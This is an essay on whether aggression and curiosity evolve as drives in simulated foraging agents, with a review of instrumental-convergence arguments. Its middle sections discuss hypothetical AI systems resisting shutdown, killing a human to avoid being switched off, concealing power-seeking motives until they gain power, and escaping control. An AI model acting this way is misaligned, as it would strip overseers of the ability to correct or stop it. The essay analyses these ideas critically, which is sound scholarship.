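# Whether aggression and curiosity emerge as instrumental drives in evolving populations of artificial agents

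## What aggression, curiosity and a drive mean for simulated agents

Researchers in the field of artificial life build small simulated worlds, fill them with simple programs called agents, and watch how the agents' behaviour changes over many generations. In some of these worlds the agents come to attack one another, or to range far from where they began, although nobody rewarded them for doing so. They may have acquired something like an animal's drives, because a taste for fighting or for novelty helped their ancestors survive, or they may only have picked up a few useful reflexes. Either way the behaviour would be *instrumental*, meaning useful as a means to something else, here staying alive and leaving offspring. Whether it would also be a *drive* is harder to settle, and depends a good deal on what that word can mean for a small neural network.

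Artificial agents can evolve in a simulated world as simple as a square grid where food grows too slowly to feed them all. Each agent can move, eat, attack an agent in front of it, or use what it has stored to make a copy of itself. The first agents act more or less at random, and many starve. Many thousands of time steps later, their descendants head for food, and some kill their neighbours and eat what they were carrying. One example is the world in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), which can hold more than 60,000 agents.

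### One life on the grid

At every time step the agent receives a set of numbers from its sensors. In the fullest version of the world, these cover its age, health and stores, the resources in its cell, a compass direction, and a picture of the 7 × 7 patch of cells around it. A neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each possible action, and the program uses those probabilities to draw one action. This rule for choosing actions from sensor readings is the agent's *policy*. The networks of Bejjani and colleagues have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable weights and no memory, so the same readings always produce the same probabilities.

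Every action uses energy and water, and resting uses the least energy. An agent that runs short of either loses health quickly, and aging also reduces health, at a slowly increasing rate. When health reaches zero, the agent dies and everything it carried drops into its cell. An attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square directly in front of the attacker. The attacker can then step forward and eat what they dropped, which is the only material benefit of attacking.

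An agent that has gathered enough resources can reproduce. The child appears directly behind its parent, with some of the parent's resources and a copy of the parent's weights, which the program mutates by adding small random changes (drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.03). Generations overlap, so parents and children compete for the same food. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026) that agents that gather resources better reproduce more, so their traits spread.

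*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) uses a simpler world in which energy is the only resource. A newborn has 65 units, a plant adds 20, and an agent needs at least 85 to reproduce, which uses 30. A parent that reproduces at the threshold drops to 55 and needs two more plants before it can reproduce again, even if it uses no energy in the meantime. The grid has 10,000 cells, and each cell without a plant has a 0.3% chance per step of growing one, so on average at most 30 plants appear per step. Those plants supply 600 units of energy, or 0.24 per agent when the population is at its maximum of 2,500. At that rate, an agent would need 125 steps to gain the 30 units used to produce one child.

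*Scarcity* means a supply of resources too small for every agent present to survive and reproduce. It depends on the number of agents as much as on the plants. With 250 agents on the same grid, each agent's maximum share would be ten times higher. The experimenter therefore does not simply set the level of scarcity. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) observed population and food rising and falling in linked cycles, much as predators and prey do. The population grew during easy periods until competition became fierce again.

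### Who decides which agents get copied

*Fitness* has two meanings in this literature. In much of evolutionary computation, it is the score an agent receives under a rule written by the experimenter. In the usual loop, described in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023), the program generates a batch of mutated policies, runs and scores each one, and moves the next batch toward the best scorers. In worlds like that of Bejjani and colleagues, there is no scoring rule, and fitness is the number of descendants an agent leaves. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) write in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that the fitness function in such worlds "is not defined anywhere". Hamon and colleagues let agents reproduce if they keep their energy above a threshold for long enough, remove them if it falls below a minimum, and never reset the environment. In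 some mixed designs, agents breed freely until the world is full, and the program then deletes the lowest scorer to make room for each newborn.

The difference between selection by a score and selection through survival alone matters for any claim that the experimenter did not ask for aggression. If a score counts food eaten, and killing yields food, the experimenter has indirectly rewarded killing. Selection through survival alone weakens that objection, but I don't think it removes it, because someone still chose the penalty for attacking and the value of a corpse. Those choices create *selection pressures*, features of the environment that make agents with one trait leave more copies than agents without it. Researchers also tune these worlds until they stop collapsing. Three of Hamon and colleagues' five runs collapsed after several generations, and their detailed analysis covers one run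 that lasted.

### Changing between lives and changing within one

Reinforcement learning alters agents by another route. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, from a *reward function*, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to increase the total reward the agent can expect:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent attacks a neighbour and gains food. If it is a reinforcement learner with a reward for food, the algorithm makes it more likely to attack again in similar circumstances. If it is one of Bejjani and colleagues' agents, the food doesn't change how likely it is to attack, but gives it a better chance of leaving children with the same tendency. John quotes Walsman as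 saying that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

An agent whose weights stay fixed for life can still change its behaviour. The networks of Hamon and colleagues include a memory component, which lets an agent act differently after different experiences. In animals, evolution shapes what they find rewarding, and learning then shapes what they do (evolved reward functions are covered later). Some simulations look evolutionary but rely on learning to shape behaviour. The agents of Abrantes and colleagues move, eat, attack and reproduce on a grid, but their genomes do not encode their policies. A learning algorithm trains those policies, using a reward that adds up, over all living agents, the share of genes each has in common with the learner. Aggression in that simulation is therefore evidence about what learners do when they are rewarded for spreading their genes.

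### Behaviours and dispositions

*How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of children and other primates, gives the common definition of aggression: behaviour that inflicts damage or other unpleasantness on another individual. It adds that research on humans often also requires the aggressor to believe the act will do harm. It is hard to see what that condition would mean for a memoryless network, so for simulated agents *aggression* is behaviour that harms or displaces another agent, usually to take or keep a resource. This definition includes accidental harm. For example, Bejjani and colleagues ran some populations that could attack but had no vision. Those agents could not sense their neighbours, but their attacks still killed any that were in the way.

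*Exploration* is behaviour that takes an agent to places or options whose value it does not yet know. *Curiosity* is a disposition to seek new information even when no immediate payoff follows. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* recounts that the psychologist Berlyne made the same distinction, treating curiosity as the motivation underlying exploratory behaviour. Some of Hamon and colleagues' agents explore by travelling mostly in straight lines and eating what they come across. This does not show that they are curious, because a network that outputs "forward" whatever its sensors register would cover the same ground without any curiosity.

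"Instrumental" has two senses here. *Boredom and curiosity* uses "instrumental curiosity" for the urge to seek information that will soon lead to a reward, and "non-instrumental curiosity" for the urge to seek information without that link. Curiosity as defined above can be non-instrumental in that sense and still be instrumental in the evolutionary sense, if agents that have it leave more offspring over a lifetime. *Metacognition of curiosity* raises this possibility for humans, suggesting that the desire for useless information may have evolved because information is generally useful.

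### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who reports that a population "became aggressive" could mean any of these:

- The behaviour occurs. Agents attack at some measurable rate.
- The behaviour is a *conditional response*. Agents attack when particular cues are present, such as another agent standing on their food, and otherwise leave each other alone.
- The behaviour expresses a *drive*, an internal disposition that keeps pushing toward a kind of outcome across situations, including some where it no longer pays.

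Counting attacks doesn't show whether agents attack in response to a particular cue. To test that, an experimenter has to vary the cue and keep everything else constant. Hamon and colleagues did this for greed. They took 50 evolved agents out of the main world and put each one alone in three small test environments that differed only in how much food they held at the start. They measured how often an agent that had food in view went on to eat some. Nine of the 50 were greedier when food was sparse than when it was plentiful. The other 41 showed no significant difference, so a population average can be misleading about individual agents. Greed is not aggression, but the same procedure would work for attacks.

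The cue can also be internal to the agent. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev gave their agents a hunger signal, $M_E = \max\{(R_0 - R)/R_0,\ 0\}$, where $R$ is the agent's current energy and $R_0$ an optimal level. Agents without such internal signals evolved responses that depended only on their surroundings, which the researchers call simple reflexes. Agents with the signals stopped trying to mate when they were low on energy and concentrated on food. The researchers call this purposeful behaviour, but under the definitions used here it is a conditional response unless someone shows that it continues where it is no longer useful.

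"Drive" has meant different things, and *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* notes that a concise definition is hard to find. Clark Hull, the psychologist most closely associated with drive theory, used it to mean a motivation that arises from a need. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, thought of it as energy that builds up inside an animal until a behaviour releases it. According to *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, biologists have largely discarded the view of instinct that grew out of Lorenz's model, although some behaviours, such as sleep after deprivation, rebound in roughly the way he described. A simulated agent can have a drive in the sense used here without anything building up inside it.

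### Testing for a drive

The test is whether the behaviour persists once it no longer brings a benefit. Psychologists use a version called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward, then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, with no reward available, those with only moderate training pressed less, which suggests they had been pressing to get the reward. A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill of the reward before the test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that briefly trained mice pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour they had been working for than after 45 minutes with a different one.

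According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, the usual conclusion about animals that keep pressing is that the action has become a habit, which runs regardless of the current value of its outcome. This is a real problem for the persistence test, because habits and drives both survive the removal of the payoff, although only a drive pushes toward an outcome. The problem is worse with evolved agents. If the rules of the Bejjani world were changed so that corpses dropped nothing, an agent with fixed weights and no memory would go on attacking just as often whenever its sensors gave the same readings, because nothing in it can register the change. Persistence of that kind would be guaranteed in advance, so it would be very weak evidence of a drive.

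So the test has to include a change of situation as well as a loss of payoff. *What does it mean to be an agent?* characterises goal-directed systems as ones that maintain an end state by compensating for disturbances. A test on the grid could therefore take a well-fed agent, change the cues that normally accompany a fight, and disable its usual means of attack. If the agent stops being aggressive as soon as rivals change colour, it was responding to their colour. If it starts to block or crowd out rivals when it can no longer kill them, even with more food around than it can eat, the case for a drive becomes fairly strong. Watching whether attacks die out over later generations measures how fast selection removes a useless trait, but doesn't show what was going on inside any one agent.

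The payoff also has to be completely gone. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when a devaluation procedure fails to devalue the outcome, researchers wrongly class goal-directed actions as habits. This mistake is easy to make in the grid, because killing an agent removes a competitor for nearby plants even if the corpse yields no food. An experimenter who removes the food from corpses and sees the attacks continue has not yet shown that attacking no longer benefits the attacker.

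### What can emerge when the programmer supplies the attack

The attack action is in the program from the start, so aggression "emerges" only in the sense that agents evolve when to attack, whom, and how often. The clearest case is Turchin and Burtsev's model in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (2006), where evolution builds strategies from elementary actions instead of choosing from a ready-made list. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006), the first agents moved toward food, ate it, or divided, and every other connection between sensing and acting had a weight of zero. They were able to attack but had no tendency to do so until mutation supplied one. The population then evolved several strategies that game theorists had already described, including one in which an agent attacks intruders in its own cell and ignores agents in neighboring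 cells.

Other simulations support weaker claims. Bejjani and colleagues start from random weights, so some early attacks are expected by chance, and only a later change in their rate or accuracy is informative. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) describes a founding genome designed to make agents approach food, try to mate with willing partners, and both turn away from and attack agents that were attacking. If the paper had found retaliation in later generations, that would have shown that selection kept a response the designers had built in.

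Exploration has a stronger claim to be emergent in this respect, because researchers don't give agents an "explore" action. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues can turn left, turn right or step forward, and they evolve to combine these moves into long trips from water to land and back. Aggression could in principle arise in the same way. Two agents cannot share a cell in that world, and an agent can eat only what lies in its own cell, so one that stays on a patch of food keeps others off it even with the attack action switched off. *Defining and Clarifying the Terms Canine Possessive Aggression and Resource Guarding* proposes a similarly broad definition of guarding in dogs, which covers running away with an item as well as biting. An experimenter who counts only attack actions would miss agents that guard food by occupying its cell.

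## Three views on where such drives come from

Suppose some evolved foragers passed the test for a drive by continuing to harm rivals after it stopped benefiting them. We still wouldn't know why they had the drive, or whether a machine with a different history would have it too. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun trace drives for dominance and survival to natural selection, and expect machines that never evolved to lack them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that almost any capable agent with a goal will find survival, resources and information useful, whatever its history. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thinks agents may turn whatever reliably helped them during training into lasting motives. All of them were writing mainly about advanced AI, so it isn't obvious what their arguments imply for foragers on a grid.

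### Drives as a product of natural selection

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, *Scientific American*, 2019) argues that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. The article defines intelligence as the ability to learn and to apply what is learned in reaching a goal, whatever that goal is. Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave more offspring. Natural selection wired the goals of surviving and reproducing into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems did not go through that process, so their designers can give them intelligence in the service of any goal without also giving them a survival instinct.

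As evidence, Zador and LeCun cite clever animals that are not especially domineering. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. But male elephants often fight over females, and male orangutans occasionally do. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

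This is decent evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce dominance, but much weaker evidence that only an inherited drive could produce it. Male elephants fight in a setting where only the strongest get to mate, so fighting benefits the winners. An animal or machine that could work out when fighting is beneficial might fight in the same situations without any instinct for it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry holds a more conditional version of the view. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), he argues that we shouldn't expect AI systems to develop instincts for self-preservation and selfishness unless we let them evolve through blind natural selection, in which nobody with foresight picks the survivors. He also doubts that a highly intelligent system must have goals. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he remarks that two equally smart systems could have quite different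 aims, or no aims, in which case they might do nothing.

Zador, LeCun and Boudry would expect animal-like drives, including aggression, in Bejjani and colleagues' evolved foragers, if the agents are complex enough to have drives at all, because no one chooses which agents become parents. Aggression among these foragers therefore can't count against their view. Aggression in systems that learned everything within one lifetime, with no ancestors and no instruction to fight, would be harder to reconcile with it.

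### Useful whatever the goal

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. To serve that goal, the robot should try to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could then no longer play. It should also acquire more space, time, energy and matter, which help with chess as they do with almost any other goal. The goal gives it no reason to care whether it hurts anyone in the process. Omohundro's argument applies whether the robot runs on a neural network, a theorem prover or a genetic algorithm, because it requires only that the robot have a goal and enough ability to predict which actions serve it.

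Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This is a claim about defaults, so such a tendency could still vanish as soon as it stopped serving the goal, whereas a drive in the stronger sense would persist.

Omohundro also argues that natural selection, markets and self-modification can each lead capable systems to pursue goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Rivals in a market can use such inconsistencies to take an agent's money, and competing species exploit them until selection removes the fault. But both processes correct only the faults that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for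 all its faults, so Omohundro expects it to become more consistent than evolution or markets would make it.

Bostrom largely agrees with Zador and LeCun about final goals but disagrees with them about intermediate ones. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also grants that evolution affects what a creature cares about. An intelligent alien would probably have motives concerning food, injury and offspring because it evolved, while an artificial mind might care only about counting grains of sand.

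Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents will pursue certain intermediate goals because achieving them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this *instrumental convergence*. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive if it could still do something for that goal later, even if it places no value on its own life.

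For information, the argument has a standard formula. Let $a$ be an option, $x$ what the agent would learn, and $U$ the value of the outcome. The value of learning $x$ before choosing is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

For example, a forager might know of a patch with 5 units of food and be able to walk instead to an unseen patch, which has a 30% chance of holding 12 units and otherwise holds nothing. Without looking first, it does better to choose the known patch, because the unseen one holds an average of only 3.6 units. If it can look first without using up any food, it takes the 12 units when they are there and the 5 units when they aren't, for an average of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1. Looking is therefore worth 2.1 units, and the forager does better not to look if looking uses up more than that. If the unseen patch could never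 hold more than 5 units, looking would be worth nothing, because it could not lead to a better choice.

Bostrom's argument therefore explains why an agent would explore, but not why it would be curious. The forager could explore to secure meals far in the future, but information that will never affect any decision has no value to it. Bostrom makes this point himself and adds that an agent may prefer to know less when knowledge requires substantial resources. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

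Bostrom also limits his argument about resources. His main case is a superintelligence without serious rivals, which can gather more matter and energy with steadily less effort. He writes that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. Foragers in a grid are in both situations, because each move uses energy and every neighbour has the same attack, so Bostrom's thesis does not predict that they will fight.

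Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions the thesis even for an agent that reasons perfectly. He uses decision theory to work out which choices are more likely when such an agent's desires are drawn at random. He finds a bias toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and toward choices that leave less to chance. But he finds no better than even odds that the agent will choose what promotes its survival or brings it more resources. Critics reply that his models leave out the relevant sort of action, one that puts the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. If they are right, his result has little bearing on storing food before a shortage, which is an action of that sort.

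In one case, Omohundro's reasoning leads to something much more like a drive for aggression. An agent that can edit its own goals might add a desire to retaliate, for its own sake, against anyone who harms it, and then let rivals see the change. Rivals would have a reason to keep away because they would know the agent will retaliate even at a loss to itself. Omohundro credits the idea to Carl Shulman. The agent would adopt this desire for instrumental reasons, but would still retaliate when doing so no longer benefited it. The deterrent works only if others can read the agent's goals, which a forager that sees only a patch of nearby cells can't do.

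### The argument over the coffee robot

LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, and several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, responded with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button, and Russell argued that this follows without any hatred, survival instinct or desire for power in the machine.

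Zador objected that Russell had no basis for calling this the best policy, because killing people is risky when they retaliate and might build other robots for protection. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the model he had defined, and that changing the model did not refute this.

They were both right, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that fetching the coffee takes $n$ steps, and that at each step the human switches the robot off with probability $p$. A robot that leaves the human alone succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose also that pressing the button removes this danger but has a probability $q$ of ruining the errand in some other way, such as retaliation. Pressing is then the better choice if

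$$q < 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

In Russell's model $q$ is zero, so any positive $p$ is enough to justify attacking. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 100$, the right-hand side is about 0.095, and the robot should leave the human alone if the risk from attacking is 10% or more. Zador was in effect claiming that $q$ is nearly always large. Neither offered an estimate for a realistic case. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains that nobody in the thread saw that they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, given a particular environment and some beliefs about what its objective might be.

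LeCun wrote that people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or to leave themselves no way of adding new ones. He also argued that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would beat it, given similar computing power. Russell responded with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had run a system with billions of users to maximise clicks. It had stopped several years earlier because, in Russell's view, clicks had been the wrong objective. LeCun thought the same episode showed that people notice bad side effects and correct them.

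LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation disappears and anyone can turn it off. A purely instrumental tendency should behave this way, so this is a fair objection to anyone who pictures the robot as valuing survival for its own sake. But the tendency switches off only if the agent treats its job as finished. In an example Bostrom gave some years earlier, an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as checking doesn't require it to give up anything it cares about.

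LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans would seek to dominate. The example offers limited support because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others, so even an orangutan that reasoned perfectly about its interests might not try. Comparing the strength of the two kinds of motive would require an animal that would benefit from dominance but has no instinct for it.

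Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine-learning researcher, eventually narrowed the dispute to how closely people can make a machine's objective match what they want. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of achieving this and Russell was not.

### Motives left over from training

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo imagines researchers training many agents together in a rich virtual world and rewarding them for something simple, like gathering food. As each agent improves, the others face a harder problem and have to improve in turn. Researchers call this endless series of challenges an *autocurriculum*. To get more food than its rivals, an agent might learn to communicate, form coalitions or work out how its simulated world behaves, even though it is rewarded only for food. Ngo expects the most interesting behaviour to come from these interactions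 and to depend rather little on which reward the researchers chose.

Ngo worries about how this would affect the agents' motives. Amassing resources and building coalitions would help in nearly every situation such a world could offer, so training would repeatedly reinforce both until they became what he calls core motivations. He then supposes that someone briefly trains such an agent further for a real job, such as running a company, in which its owners don't want it to hoard anything for itself. The agent could lose its interest in resources, or it could work out that the best way to get them in the long run is to behave well until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it requires only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that a very long period of training has strengthened.

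In a footnote, Ngo separates this from Bostrom's argument, which applies to an agent that already has goals, whereas his own is about how training gives an agent its goals. For example, a forager that hoards food because it has worked out that food will help it reach some other goal should stop when food can no longer help, while one that has come to hoard for its own sake through thousands of rounds of competition should carry on. An experimenter could in principle tell the two apart by making stores useless, if the agent can notice the change. Similarly, an agent from a world where exploring nearly always led to food might come to explore for its own sake, which would be curiosity in the full sense.

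Ngo's evidence is mostly an analogy with human evolution. Selection shaped our ancestors' general skills and motives over a very long period, and a few years of learning are now enough to prepare a person for a modern job without changing their basic biological urges. The analogy also suggests a limit on how well anyone could predict an agent's motives. Evolution didn't make humans want to maximise their genetic contribution as such, which Ngo thinks is because the idea is too abstract for our motivational systems to pick up easily. Instead, it gave us motives that tended to go along with reproduction. Training might similarly leave an agent attached to something that merely accompanied food in the environment it was trained in.

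The argument is weakest where it moves from "useful throughout training" to "core motivation", because an agent might learn many separate habits that add up to hoarding without an underlying motive. Ngo wasn't sure it made sense to describe GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, as having motivations.

Later discussion of his proposal adds that selection should favour crude attractions and aversions well before it favours planning, because a creature that could predict a predator's leap to the centimetre but had no inclination to avoid it would leave few descendants. In a simulated population, reflexes such as turning toward food or striking at whatever is in front would appear first. If planning evolves later, it might turn these reflexes into goals, or it might develop alongside them and leave them unchanged. Animals seem to show both patterns. Only the first would lead an agent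 with an evolved attack reflex to look for new ways to attack.

In Ngo's view, gradual adjustment by a learning algorithm can produce the motive without natural selection in the strict sense, as long as the same things keep proving useful. The agent can acquire the motive without being a good reasoner, although it has to be one later to conceal the motive.

### Whether AI systems already undergo natural selection

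Zador and LeCun assume that AI systems do not evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, denied this in the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*. Boudry and Friederich's journal article *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry's essay has the same main title) sets out his argument before criticising it. Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks thinks AI development meets all three because there are many systems, some succeed better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. He argues that companies and governments under pressure to beat their rivals will adopt whichever agents work best, and he expects those agents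 to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development roughly meets the conditions. They deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions can hold whether a harsh environment or a breeder does the selecting. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and they argue that AI development is some way from the standard case on most of them. The table compares AI development with a simulated world of the kind Bejjani and colleagues built.

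| | Simulated foragers | Commercial AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What decides which agents get copied | Whether they survive and gather enough to reproduce | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
| Where new variants come from | Small random changes to the weights | Largely changes that engineers choose |
| Where a new agent gets its traits | One parent | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
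| Size of the steps | Small | Often complete redesigns |

The first row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. They call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. They don't equate domestication with safety, because breeders can select for viciousness, as some did with fighting dogs and as an army might with weapons. But they deny that competition by itself pushes toward selfishness. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid and regulators punish airlines that crash.

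Boudry and Friederich discuss some limits of the comparison with airlines. AI has many more uses than an aircraft, and engineers understand its inner workings far less well. They answer that breeders knew nothing of molecular genetics either and still got docile animals. But they also quote Darwin's observation that a human breeder can act only on external and visible characters, whereas nature acts on every internal organ. This raises a difficulty, because a developer who selects for good behaviour is in the breeder's position and would keep a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

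Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility and find it close to circular, because a system that hides selfish motives must already have them, and the argument was supposed to explain where they come from. This reply works fairly well against Hendrycks but not against Ngo, who separately traces the motives to earlier training in which they were useful. Boudry and Friederich also leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their article. They conclude that nobody has made a compelling case for selfish AI arising through market selection, which leaves the other routes open.

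They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could take over if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Drives for dominance and self-preservation would then be likely to follow after many generations. But they think systems clever enough to escape might instead direct their own development with foresight. Simulated foragers have no such foresight, and blind selection already shapes their populations.

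### Where the views part

Five disagreements remain, and evidence from simulations bears on some of them much more than on others.

- Whether scarcity alone selects for these behaviours. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish agents by default, and Boudry and Friederich agree when nobody guides the selection. Bostrom's remarks on rivals of equal power suggest that grabbing more may often cost more than it brings in. Ngo lists coalition-building next to resource-gathering among the motives he expects, so on his account a hungry world could also produce cooperators. For exploration, the value-of-information formula already implies that scarcity isn't enough. There has to be something worth finding, and looking has to be cheap.

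- Whether the result is a drive. The reasoning agents of Omohundro and Bostrom would drop aggression or exploration once it ceased to serve their goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason, and compares such tendencies to filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do and nobody has an urge to do. Ngo expects motives that outlast their usefulness, and Zador and LeCun think of inherited instincts in the same way. A population of simple foragers might have neither reasons nor motives, only reflexes.

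- Whether a history of selection is necessary. For Zador, LeCun and Boudry, it is, unless a designer builds the drive in. Omohundro and Bostrom need no history of any kind, only a goal and the ability to plan. Ngo needs a history of training, but the agents in it don't have to reproduce or die. Learners that have no ancestors are the obvious place to look for evidence on this.

- Whether design can remove it. LeCun thinks this is much easier with machines than with people, since engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. Omohundro thinks a capable system would treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against altering its own code, for example, it might build another machine to run the altered code instead. Ngo fears that corrections made late in training will not reach the core motivations, and proposes rewarding obedience to humans much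 earlier. Domestic animals give a mixed answer. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding for docility, but cattle had a wild ancestor's instincts to begin with, and a newly built machine need not.

- Whether the results carry over to trained AI. Boudry and Friederich give the best reason for doubt, which is that people choose which AI systems to keep. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect power-seeking in advanced AI even if every simulated population turned out peaceful, so for them the simulations settle very little. For Ngo it depends on how developers train their systems. The closer the training comes to a crowded world in which agents compete for the same food, the more an evolved forager can tell us about the result.

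## When fighting over a resource pays

Biology has an older and more exact counterpart to Bostrom's remark that agents of similar power may gain little by taking from one another. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so seldom injure each other seriously, even over mates or territory. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought selection between groups was too weak to explain so much restraint, and looked for a way restraint could benefit the individual.

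"The Logic of Animal Conflict" simulated contests between five strategies. At each move a contestant could use a conventional tactic, use a dangerous one, or retreat, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics, while "Mouse" fled as soon as its opponent used one. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse averaged 19.5, so selection would make Hawks rarer. "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless its opponent used a dangerous tactic, then responded in kind. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy did better than Retaliator, although Mouse did equally well. Contests in such a population stay conventional only because its members are ready to fight back.

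Maynard Smith and Price were looking for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that a rare alternative cannot displace once it is common. Their simulation is rather complicated for working out how scarcity should affect fighting, and most later work uses a version with two strategies.

### The hawk-dove game

*Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard rules. Two animals meet over a resource worth $V$, measured in offspring. A hawk fights if it has to. A dove gives way to a hawk, and when two doves meet, chance decides which gets the resource and neither is hurt. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its offspring by $C$. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

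| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

Let $p$ be the share of the population that plays hawk, and suppose that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are then

$$E_H = p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V, \qquad E_D = (1-p)\frac{V}{2},$$

and the difference between them is

$$E_H - E_D = \frac{V - pC}{2}.$$

Hawks do better and become more common when $p$ is below $V/C$, while doves do better when $p$ is above it. When $V$ is less than $C$, the population therefore settles at a hawk share of $V/C$. When $V$ is greater than $C$, hawks do better at any $p$, so everyone ends up playing hawk even though they would all be better off as doves. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

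The share can describe a mixture of permanent hawks and permanent doves, or a population in which every animal plays hawk with probability $V/C$. The second case passes the formal test for stability. Write $E(A,B)$ for the payoff to strategy $A$ against strategy $B$. A strategy $I$ is stable if, against $I$, every alternative $J$ does worse than $I$ does, or does equally well but $E(I,J)$ is greater than $E(J,J)$. If $I$ plays hawk with probability $V/C$ and $J$ does so with some other probability $q$, they do equally well against $I$, and

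$$E(I,J) - E(J,J) = \frac{C}{2}\left(\frac{V}{C} - q\right)^2 > 0.$$

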